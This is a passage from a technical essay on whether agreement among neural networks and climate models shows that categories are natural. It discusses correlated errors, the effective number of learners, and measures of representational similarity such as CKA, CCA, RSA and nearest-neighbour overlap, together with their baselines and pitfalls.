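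Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one type of classifier, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell too, yet that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The reason is that joint error depends on the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ as well as on the correlation ρ:

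P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two learners each have an error rate of 20 per cent, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving their error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Using a learner from a new family may therefore increase the chance of a shared error if that learner is less accurate.

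Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it cannot distinguish models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from models that are right.

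In a radiology experiment reported in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) added a shared cause on purpose. They put 169 questions to 34 language models, first without help and then with the same report of relevant medical evidence for every model. The median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85 to 97 per cent. Average accuracy also rose, from 74 to 81 per cent, so a good deal of the new agreement was on correct answers. But for 11 questions, or 7 per cent, agreement grew around a wrong answer, and no one could have identified those questions from the final votes alone.

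### The effective number of learners

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated learners into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose *n* learners' errors all vary equally, with variance σ², and each pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The average of *m* independent learners would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

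*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Twenty learners with *r* = 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent learners. Adding more learners with the same *r* never raises this effective number above 1/*r*, which is 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine leading language models from seven families. Each had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of models of the same kind would count as only about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would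 have been right 99.99 per cent.

Kohli also tested whether the difficulty of the items explained the gap between the vote's accuracy and the prediction from independence, using disagreement among the 100 people as a measure of difficulty. It explained only about 7 per cent of the gap, or 13.5 per cent with a finer measure. Most of what leads the models to make the same errors is evidently different from what divides people. Eckhardt and Lee's formula still holds, because it concerns what is difficult for the models.

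### Families of climate models

Climate scientists have dealt with related models for longer than most other researchers. Their main collection, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, accepts simulations from any centre that follows its rules, so models with different names may share much of their code. Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models from 38 centres and sorted them into 14 families. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families make up about 70 per cent of the project's sixth collection, up from 52 per cent of the fifth.

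Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, looked for relationships between models in their output instead of their code. They compared maps of average temperature and air pressure over 101 years, leaving out regions where models barely differ or where one model's own runs vary a lot. They grouped the 37 named models in the sixth collection into 19 families and checked these against published model histories. They then weighted each family equally in estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This lowered the median estimate by 0.43°C, because families with high estimates had supplied many versions.

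If climate models improve, they will resemble one another because they all resemble the real climate, and a statistician using this approach may mistake that valid agreement for shared ancestry. Merrifield and colleagues therefore judge ancestry by features that modellers have seldom tried to match to observations, and judge quality by other features. The same precaution applies to neural networks, because an investigator who discounted learners for sharing the category in question would discount the evidence they wanted to weigh. Ancestry tests should use arbitrary quirks, such as repeated misprints, that no natural category would explain.

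Related models are worth keeping even when they are discounted. RealClimate (2018), a site where climate scientists write about their field, notes that the average of all the models generally matches observations better than any individual model. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between models, but an error they all share stays in the average.

### Where the effective number misleads

An effective number depends heavily on what one measures. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models on 35 quantities, such as rainfall and upper-air temperature. On average, the 24 counted as about 7.5 or 9 models, depending on the method, but the results for single quantities ranged from about 3 to 15. These calculations removed the error pattern common to all the models. With that pattern left in, one method gave only 3 or 4. The lower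 figure is more relevant to questions about naturalness, because an error common to every learner could produce a false category.

The average correlation can also hide uneven correlations within a group. Suppose eleven of twenty learners are copies of one model and the other nine are unrelated to it and to one another. The average correlation is 0.29, and the formula gives an effective number of 3.1, although there are ten independent learners if the copies are counted once. The formula describes a simple average, which gives every copy the same weight as each of the other learners. Better weighting can recover much of the information this loses. Kohli checked for uneven correlations with a second method, based on the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, and got almost the same answer (2.16), so they were not a serious problem for those nine models.

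A low average can mislead in the opposite direction. Twenty networks that diagnose pneumonia might make unrelated mistakes on most X-rays, yet all get a few wrong because of the hooks at the edges. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a "single scalar correlation coefficient" could describe joint failure, because the probability of joint failure varies from one input to another.

The effective number is also the wrong count of likelihood ratios to multiply. In the earlier example, each learner had a ratio of 3 and the correlation between false discoveries is 0.43, so the effective number approaches 2.33 as learners are added. Raising 3 to the power 2.33 gives about 13, but the shared cause limits the true ratio to 5. The effective number is a useful warning that twenty learners may be worth two, but the strength of the evidence has to be calculated from the probabilities of agreement.

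### Four tests for a shared cause

The cheapest tests should come first, since they may show that the expensive ones are unnecessary:

1. Trace each learner's ancestry. Record who built it, which trained network it started from, and whether it learned from another model's outputs. Then compare rare mistakes and arbitrary quirks, which may reveal connections that the documentation omits. Treat near-copies as one learner.
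2. Measure the correlation between errors. This requires tasks with known answers, and nobody has a list of natural categories. Artificial images are a reasonable substitute, because the experimenter decides which groups exist and can count how often learners find the same false ones. Contradictory pairs of claims can catch some shared errors in language models when no answers are available. Low correlation on substitutes is only moderately reassuring, since the learners may still share a mistake about the category of interest.
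3. Remove the suspected data and train again. If dogs nearly always appear on grass, take out the photographs of dogs on grass and train new copies of the learners on the rest. For comparison, train others after removing an equal number of dog photographs at random, because a category may disappear simply for lack of examples. Avery's critics had a point that applies here too: the experimenter must check that the removal worked. If a simple program can still pick out the dogs from the backgrounds alone, some of the pattern remains.
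4. Train a learner without the suspected cause. It must be capable of finding the category, and it should not descend from any of the others. The experimenter should write down beforehand what each explanation predicts that it will do.

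## Choosing and calibrating a measure of similarity

Researchers must decide how to measure agreement before they can test the prediction that a new learner will agree with the others. Every measure counts some differences between representations and ignores the rest. Wu and colleagues point out that the common measures rest on different assumptions about which differences are irrelevant, so they often conflict. In 2026, several groups used different measures to study largely the same image and language networks, and reached incompatible conclusions about what the networks share.

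### Which differences count

Suppose that *x* and *y* are two uncorrelated properties of photographs, such as brightness and sharpness, each with a variance of 1. One learner stores (*x*, *y*) for each photograph, a second stores (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*), and a third stores (*x*, 10*y*). Anyone who has one of these pairs can work out the other two, so the learners all have the same information, but whether they have the same representation depends on the measure of similarity.

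Unit matching compares individual numbers. For each number *aᵢ* in learner A's list, it takes the strongest correlation with any number *bⱼ* in learner B's list, and then averages the results:

(1/*d*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |corr(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*)|,

where *d* is the length of A's list. The order of the numbers and the scale of each one make no difference, so the first and third learners score 1. The first and second score only 0.71, because *x* + *y* mixes two properties that the first learner keeps apart.

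Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of the numbers. It finds the weighted sum of A's numbers and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next such pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations:

(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ)/*r*.

All three learners score 1 with one another, because weighted sums can undo both a rotation and a stretch.

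Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation but not stretching. Its formula uses covariances, which, unlike correlations, grow with the size of the numbers:

CKA = Σ cov(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*)² / √[Σ cov(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*)² × Σ cov(*bᵢ*, *bⱼ*)²].

Each sum runs over all pairs of numbers. For the first and second learners, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is √(2 × 8) = 4, so the score is 1. For the first and third, the numerator is 1² + 10² = 101 and the denominator is √(2 × 10,001), or about 141, so the score is about 0.71.

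Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which Huh and colleagues used for images and captions, is the average share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that two representations have in common:

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*,

where *n* is the number of items, and *N*ₐ(*i*) and *N*ᵦ(*i*) are item *i*'s neighbours in A and B. If a learner moved two distant clusters even farther apart, every list would stay the same.

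Two other measures are common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of items by their distance in each representation and correlates the two rankings. The Procrustes measure rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible, then scores how far apart the matching items remain.

| Measure | Changes that don't affect the score |
|---|---|
| Unit matching | Reordering the numbers or rescaling any of them |
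| Canonical correlation | Any reversible linear recombination of the numbers, including stretching |
| Linear CKA | Shifting, rotating or resizing the whole arrangement |
| Procrustes | Shifting or rotating the whole arrangement |
| RSA | Any change that keeps the pairs of items in the same order of distance |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each item's nearest neighbours |

If a category is a cluster of items, unit matching is too strict, because rotating an arrangement leaves its clusters intact. CCA is too lenient, because it ignores stretching, which can create or destroy clusters. The third learner's arrangement is stretched in this way, so it puts two photographs close together whenever they are equally sharp, almost regardless of brightness. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, similarly recount that Kornblith and colleagues proposed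 CKA in 2019 because CCA ignored the difference between large and small variations, which made trained networks look like untrained ones. CCA is still a reasonable choice for testing a different claim, that two learners contain the same information.

### Where zero lies

A similarity score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated representations would score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues show that for several measures this null baseline is well above zero and depends on a network's width (how many numbers it assigns to each item).

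If two learners independently give each of *n* items *d* random numbers, the linear CKA between them will be about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, lists of 256 numbers score about 0.2, lists of 1,024 score 0.5 and lists of 4,096 score 0.8. This happens because random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so the two arrangements have nearly the same shape even if the learners have nothing in common. Longer lists also inflate the score when the learners do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model of two partly related representations, that CKA approaches 1 as the lists get longer, whatever the true similarity is.

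Neighbour overlap has a lower baseline, which doesn't depend on width. If the two lists of neighbours are unrelated, each item on A's list has probability *k*/(*n* − 1) of being on B's, so the expected overlap is also *k*/(*n* − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is just under 0.01.

Deeper networks can also look more alike merely because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so many report the best score over all pairs, as Huh and colleagues did. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would be about one standard deviation above average, and the best of 384 about three. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

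Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by shuffling the items:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the best score, *s*.
2. Shuffle one network's items at random, so that images go with the wrong captions. Use the same shuffle for all of that network's layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Pool *s* with the shuffled scores and find the threshold *τ* that only the top 5 per cent exceed.
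6. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

The correction leaves a perfect score at 1 but can reverse a ranking. For example, two wide networks with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 get a corrected score of 0.20, while two narrow ones with a score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.20 get 0.31.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to vision and language networks, using 1,024 images and their captions. They also checked how closely the similarity scores followed the language models' ability, because Huh and colleagues had taken such a trend as evidence of convergence.

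| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (on a smaller set of networks) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements are converging. Even so, all 204 pairs of networks scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the overall arrangements have something in common. This existing similarity may matter more to whether a category is natural than whether better models are more alike.

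Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the trend. The threshold is the highest shuffled score across all pairs of layers, so a single pair with a high baseline can set it. Suppose one pair of layers from two networks scores 0.75, and would score 0.30 if the items were shuffled, while another pair scores 0.70 even when shuffled. The first pair's corrected score is 0.64 when measured against its own baseline, but only 0.17 when measured against the highest baseline of any pair.

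In one family of language models, the correction reversed an upward trend with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual networks, without knowing how well the networks matched. When they chose the layer beforehand, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend stayed upward. They therefore consider global convergence an open question, which seems right.

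Shuffling also sets zero at no relationship at all, which is easy to exceed. In the imagined recordings from a wood, networks that agreed only about day and night would score above it. Gröger and colleagues mention that items which come in groups need restricted shuffles, so the investigator could shuffle recordings only with others from the same hour. Every shuffled score would then include the agreement about the time of day, and the correction would subtract it. Untrained networks provide a different zero, set at the agreement that inputs and design produce without any learning.

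Khaous and Wisniewski compared several such controls. They used RSA to test how well speech networks recover the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which phoneticians can measure from the recordings without a network. Trained speech and audio networks had a median score of 0.90 across 15 languages. Untrained ones scored 0.50, and a network trained only on images scored 0.33. Simple measurements of the sound's spectrum, which involve no learning, scored 0.85, so the trained networks' score is less impressive than the other two controls suggest.

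### The grain of the comparison

Suppose we have four dogs and four lorries. In each group, two items are large and two are small, and one of each size is black and the other white. Learners A and B both separate the dogs from the lorries. Within each group, A puts items of the same size together, while B puts items of the same colour together.

At *k* = 3, every dog's neighbours are the other three dogs in both learners, and likewise for the lorries, so the overlap is 1. At *k* = 1, the large black dog's neighbour is the large white dog for A and the small black dog for B. Every item has the same kind of mismatch, so the overlap is 0, which is below the chance level of 1/7. Both scores are correct, because the learners share the categories of dogs and lorries but no finer ones.

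The size of the collection also affects how fine-grained the measure is. When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 10 and enlarged the collection from 1,024 captioned images to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both networks may match a photograph of a car to the same item simply because it shows another vehicle. In a huge one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same model of car. The overlap stayed stable when *k* was always 1 per cent of the collection, and the same was true for sound and video.

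Finding the same ten items among millions is harder for any two networks, so Koepke and colleagues also compared networks of the same kind. As the collection grew, overlap between two vision networks or two language models fell by at most about half, while image–text overlap at *k* = 1 fell roughly fiftyfold. Image–text overlap still fell when every image had a new description of about 500 words, so poor captions weren't the main reason.

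They also checked whether the original trend holds for newer language models. A line fitted to Huh and colleagues' models partly predicted the newer models' overlap from their ability at text prediction or common-sense inference. With ability at science, arithmetic, general knowledge or logic, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap.

A further drop in overlap comes from a flaw in the measure. Neighbour overlap assumes that each image has one caption and each caption one image. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to twelve generated images per caption, and as they added images, overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. The vision network's nearest neighbours were now other pictures for the same caption, but the language model had only one copy of that caption, so its nearest neighbours were necessarily different captions. CKA and RSA hardly changed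 on the same representations, so the arrangements were about as similar as before.

Much of the dispute between the two groups is about what counts as "local". For Gröger and colleagues, ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local because they are each item's closest few. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten out of 1,024 is the nearest 1 per cent, which they consider coarse because in a collection of a million it would be 10,000 photographs. They think the "local" agreement that survived the correction and the "global" agreement that didn't both reflect the same broad overlap.

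Shi and colleagues accept that a larger collection makes the test finer, but argue that the fall need not mean that the networks organise the world differently. They show that the number of neighbours on which two networks differ depends on how many items cross the boundary of the neighbourhood. In a dense collection that boundary is very close to each item, so small displacements are enough to change the list of neighbours. Any two representations that differ slightly will therefore give different nearest neighbours if the collection is dense enough. The comparison with networks of the same kind partly answers this objection, because image and text networks differ from each other by more than two vision networks do.

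Some of Koepke and colleagues' other results make the contrast between coarse and fine agreement look less sharp. They applied RSA to ImageNet photographs with long captions. When they compared class averages, a vision network and a language model scored 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision networks. When they compared photographs within a single class, agreement between a vision network and a language model was 77 to 85 per cent of that between two vision networks. Relative to the agreement between vision networks, then, fine agreement was about as high as coarse agreement by this measure.

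For natural categories, the claim being tested should determine how fine-grained the measure of similarity is. If the claim is that dogs are a natural category, it doesn't matter whether two learners agree about which spaniels are most alike. But for a claim about spaniels, agreement on the nearest 1 per cent of a general collection of photographs is probably too coarse a test.

### Relations and distances

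Gröger et al. compared neighbour lists, which are local and contain no distances, with measures such as CKA, which are global and depend on distances. You et al. objected that this comparison changes both the scale and the use of distances at once. To separate the two, they built each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. They then counted the links that two networks' trees share, regardless of length, which gave them a global measure without distances.

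After the shuffling correction, tree overlap rose with model ability much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores correlated at 0.97 across the 204 pairs of networks. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. At one intermediate setting, a link whose two lengths differ by 10 per cent counts as about 0.4 of a link. That setting reduced neighbour overlap to 39 per cent of its original value and tree overlap to 35 per cent. Stricter settings also flattened the trend with ability. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart the items are.

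The conclusion about distances seems sound, but the global part of the conclusion about relations is doubtful. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, you could add it, remove a longer link from the loop it creates, and get a shorter tree. In the networks they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap at *k* = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links increases with model size.

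Tests of agreement can be ordered by strength. Two learners that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances, and if they agree on the order, they must have the same neighbour lists. But two learners can pass a weaker test and fail a stronger one. In the form that Huh and colleagues argued for mathematically, the platonic hypothesis requires agreement on all distances, while the main evidence for it came from neighbour lists. A claim about categories requires much less. Linking every item to its *k* nearest neighbours produces connected groups, and two learners can agree on these groups without having the same neighbour lists. Evidence that is too weak for the platonic hypothesis may therefore be enough for a claim about categories.

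Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why networks would agree on neighbours but not on distances. Suppose every object has a short list of attributes, and a learner represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. A photograph of a dog might be some "animal" plus some "furry" plus some "tame", with a little noise. The attributes are the same for every learner, but the directions, amounts and noise differ. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, two objects will be close together whenever they share enough attributes. Learners will then agree on neighbours, but their distances will differ because the amounts do.

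To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These versions were often more alike across image and text networks than the originals. Subtracting each network's average representation also consistently increased similarity, which is a reason to centre the data before comparing neighbours. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. This pattern fits noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the noise.

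This account makes agreement on neighbours less puzzling, but it doesn't help much with naturalness. It assumes that the list of attributes belongs to the object, which is close to what someone investigating natural categories wants to find out. If people's captions consistently mention that dogs are furry and tame, learners could get the same list from the captions.

Bangachev and colleagues also question whether the effect of width is only an artefact. A longer list of numbers leaves more room for attribute directions to be nearly perpendicular, so wider networks may really be more alike, which could well explain part of the effect. But when Gröger and colleagues compared vision networks of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the shuffled scores, which contain no real similarity, also rose with width.

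### Features with large variance

The toy learners with dogs and lorries also show a bias in many measures towards distinctions with a large spread. Suppose both learners record dog or lorry as +5 or −5. Learner A also records large or small as +1 or −1, and learner B records black or white the same way. The linear CKA between them is 625/626, or 0.998, although they share only one of their two distinctions and no item has the same nearest neighbour in both. CKA depends on squared covariances, so a distinction with five times the spread counts 625 times as much.

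Koepke and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They started with only the few directions along which each network's representations vary most, then gradually added the rest. The RSA score between a vision network and a language model was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. The same three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, so the CKA score barely changed as the others were added. This helps explain why image–text pairs reach 83 to 92 per cent of the vision networks' level on CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent on RSA over the whole collection.

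The features with the most variance are not always the most important, so a measure biased towards them can mislead. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that show this. In one, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to answer an easy question, whether a particular input was on, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. It learned to answer both perfectly, even for combinations of inputs it had never seen. Yet in its last internal layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

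By RSA, a network trained on both questions looked much like one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained only on the hard question didn't look particularly similar to one another. Lampinen and colleagues trace this bias toward the easy feature to two main causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the representation. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in several ways that produce different internal representations.

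Two learners might get a high score because both register something simple, such as whether a photograph shows sky. Worse, every learner might have a category that takes complicated processing to recognise but hardly affects the scores. CCA avoids this bias towards large variations by giving small ones the same weight, but this also gives a lot of weight to noise. No general-purpose measure avoids both problems, which is a good reason to test for the category itself.

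### Fitting the measure to the claim

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) recommends choosing a measure that suits the purpose of the comparison, rather than a popular one. The paper's purpose was to tell families of networks apart, and the stricter measures did this better. Those measures may not suit someone investigating naturalness, because they were selected for finding differences between families, while the investigator wants to know whether the families share particular categories despite those differences.

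Suppose an investigator wants to test the claim that dogs are a natural category, using 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show dogs. The investigator can take each dog photograph's 49 nearest neighbours and count how many show dogs. Chance alone would give an average of between two and three. If the average is 45 in every learner, then every learner has a cluster of dogs, however differently the learners arrange everything else. An overall similarity score can't replace this test, because two learners could score high by arranging the other 950 photographs in nearly the same way, even if both scatter the dogs among them.

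If nobody has named a category in advance, one learner's clusters can replace the dogs, as with the recordings from the wood.

The right measure depends on the claim. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) suits the claim that learners contain the same information, provided there are many more items than numbers representing each item. With as many numbers as items, weighted sums of those numbers can reproduce any pattern across the items, so even random representations correlate perfectly. The claim that learners are converging on a single model of reality requires a measure that accounts for distances between items, and agreement at every level of detail.

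The investigator should choose the measure before seeing any scores, along with the items, the layers, the value of *k*, the method for setting zero and the score that would count as agreement. Someone who tries six measures, four values of *k* and every pair of layers can nearly always find a combination that supports the conclusion they hoped for. The shuffling correction accounts for the choice among layers only because it repeats that choice on every shuffle, so it can't account for choices the investigator made informally and didn't record.

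### Agreement among several measures

Using many measures instead of choosing one, and trusting whatever they agree on, relies on a robustness argument about measures. That argument can fail in the same ways as one about learners.

Some measures are nearly the same. Gröger and colleagues note that the RV coefficient, an older statistic, is identical to linear CKA once the data are centred, so counting both would count one measure twice. Tree overlap and neighbour overlap are distinct, but if Shi and colleagues are right about the shared links, these two measures are closer to one than to two.

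Different measures can also share a processing step that distorts them all in the same way. CKA, Procrustes and a version of CCA all lost most of their trend with model ability after the shuffling correction, but for each measure the correction took the best score over all layers. If that step can remove a real trend from CKA, it may have done the same to the others, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems for the conclusion that global convergence is an illusion.

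Every measure of similarity depends on which items are compared. Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much this matters by changing the vowels in their comparison. With the original vowels, trained speech networks beat the simple spectral measurements by about 0.055. Replacing some vowels without changing their number moved this gap by 0.146 on average, while changing only the number had almost no effect. These choices changed their ranking of the languages but not their ranking of the networks. No measure could have revealed this problem, because each uses only the items the investigator supplies.

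Measures are more useful together when they have different faults. Koepke and colleagues used such measures to find out why the overlap between neighbour lists fell when they added images to each caption. Neighbour lists are sensitive to crowding, while CKA and RSA are much less so. The CKA and RSA scores stayed steady, so the fall was probably due to crowding rather than a real change in the arrangements. But all three measures used the same generated images, so comparing them would not have revealed a feature that the image generator introduced and real photographs lack.

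## What disagreement among learners shows

In the earlier example, five learners shared a cause of error. When a sixth learner without that cause of error agreed with them, the probability that a category was natural rose from 0.36 to 0.77. If the sixth learner had missed the category, the probability would have fallen to about 0.06. This learner misses 10 per cent of natural categories and 85 per cent of the others, so a miss is 8.5 times as likely when the category is not natural.

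Doubt about whether a learner can detect a category weakens the evidence from its disagreement but not from its agreement. Suppose there is an even chance that the sixth learner's sensor cannot detect the category. This halves the probability that the learner finds it, to 0.45 if the category is natural and 0.075 if it isn't, so agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 6. But the probability of a miss is now 0.55 if the category is natural and 0.925 if it isn't, so a miss counts against naturalness by only 1.7 to 1. The probability that the category is natural then falls to 0.25 instead of 0.06.

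A low similarity score may come from the measure or its grain, so an investigator should first test whether the learner has the category. If the learner lacks a category that others have, there are five possible causes. The learner may have been unable to find the category, may have had no use for it, or may hold the same information in another form. The world may support several good classifications. Or the category may be an artefact of the learners that have it. It makes sense to check for an artefact last, because each of the other causes can make a natural category look like an artefact.

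### Categories a learner could not find

Male and female blue tits look almost the same to people, but the male's crown reflects more ultraviolet light, which the birds can see. Ordinary cameras record almost none of this light, so a network trained on their photographs would probably put both sexes in one cluster. That would be very weak evidence that the division between the sexes is unnatural.

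The best test is to supply the missing sensor. An experimenter could photograph the same birds in ultraviolet light and train a network with the same architecture and objective on the new pictures. If the sexes now separate, the missing sensor was the cause. Without an ultraviolet camera, the experimenter could train a separate network on labelled photographs, as with the recordings of deer, to check whether the photographs contain enough information to tell the sexes apart.

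A learner may also have had too little data or too small a network. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test consists of 23 puzzles about abstract shapes. In early studies, networks did well on puzzles about position but badly on those that depend on whether two shapes are the same. One group suggested that such puzzles probably require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a network without feedback, already trained on ImageNet. With 28,000 training examples, it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles. The earlier failures therefore reflected the particular networks and their training rather than a limit on what networks without feedback can learn.

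A learner may lack a category because it is too small or has seen too little data. An experimenter can check this by training the same learner on increasing amounts of data, and then training larger versions of it. If the category emerges gradually, this explanation is probably right.

### Categories a learner had no use for

A network trained to remove noise from photographs, like those that scored lowest in Mahner and colleagues' comparison of tasks, may not need to represent dogs as a category. The photographs contain information that distinguishes dogs from other animals, but the training objective doesn't reward the network for keeping it.

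If a learner doesn't group dogs together, we can test whether its objective is responsible by changing the objective and keeping the sensors, data and architecture the same. The new objective shouldn't name the category, because a network trained to output the label "dog" will usually learn to separate whatever its trainers call dogs, even if they chose the animals arbitrarily. It should be a task that a natural category would help with, such as predicting how an animal will move or what sound it will make. If dogs now form a cluster, the old objective was probably the reason they didn't before.

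If the network predicts movements and sounds well without a cluster for dogs, how much this matters depends on how naturalness is defined. On Franklin-Hall's account, a natural kind must serve most inquirers whose aims are close to ours, so a capable learner that does well without the category counts against its being a natural kind. A realist who thinks the division exists regardless of anyone's interests has much less reason to worry.

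### The same information in another form

A learner can contain the information needed to recognise dogs without putting them in a cluster. To test for this information, an investigator can keep the learner fixed and train a readout, a simple formula that predicts from the learner's representation whether a photograph shows a dog. If the readout works on new photographs, the information is there. The investigator should also try the readout on an untrained learner as a control.

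Identifiability theory helps explain why learners might store the same information differently. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. If data show only that two numbers multiply to 6, their product is identifiable but the numbers are not.

Many networks, including most language models, have a similar ambiguity. They represent an input *x* by a list of numbers **f**(*x*) and each possible answer *y* by another list **g**(*y*), and calculate

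P(*y* | *x*) = exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*)) / Σ exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*′. Only the dot products affect the probabilities. If **f**(*x*) is (1, 2) and **g**(*y*) is (3, 1), the dot product is 5. Multiplying the first number of every input by ten and dividing the first number of every answer by ten gives (10, 2) and (0.3, 1), and the dot product is still 5.

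In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed that if two models from a large family give exactly the same probabilities, their representations differ only by a reversible linear transformation, which can rotate, stretch or skew them. The models must satisfy a condition called diversity, which means that the inputs and the answers each use every dimension of the representation.

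Stretching a model's representations can create or destroy clusters, so two models can make identical predictions and still group photographs differently. In that case, the difference in grouping is not evidence about the world. A readout based on weighted sums would work equally well on both models.

It also helps to retrain the same learner from several random starts. If its versions disagree with one another about the category as much as with other learners, its training doesn't determine whether the category forms a cluster.

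### Nearly equal predictions

Real models rarely make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make almost equal predictions while their representations are far from being linear transformations of each other.

Very small probabilities have little effect on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how close two models are, but can have a large effect on the representation. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 99.9 per cent for a photograph. The first gives "dog" 0.09 per cent and "lorry" 0.01 per cent, and the second gives the reverse. The divergence between them is less than 0.003, but "dog" is nine times as likely as "lorry" in the first model and one-ninth as likely in the second. Since the representation has to produce these ratios,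 the cat may well be close to the dogs in one model and close to the lorries in the other.

Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models in which the same clusters appear in a different order. As they scaled up the numbers that represent the answers, the divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001.

They also found reordered clusters in practice when they repeatedly trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only two numbers to represent each photograph. In one version the trucks were between the cars and the ships, and in another they were between the cars and the horses. The two versions performed about equally well, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. Equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, the two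 versions' predictions weren't nearly equal, since the divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters, and in other experiments, with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

Models with close output distributions do have similar representations if the measure of closeness gives enough weight to unlikely answers. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the models' log-probabilities vary relative to each other. If that distance is at most ε and the representations have *M* dimensions, then their dissimilarity, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε. The guarantee is weak in practice. With two dimensions, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

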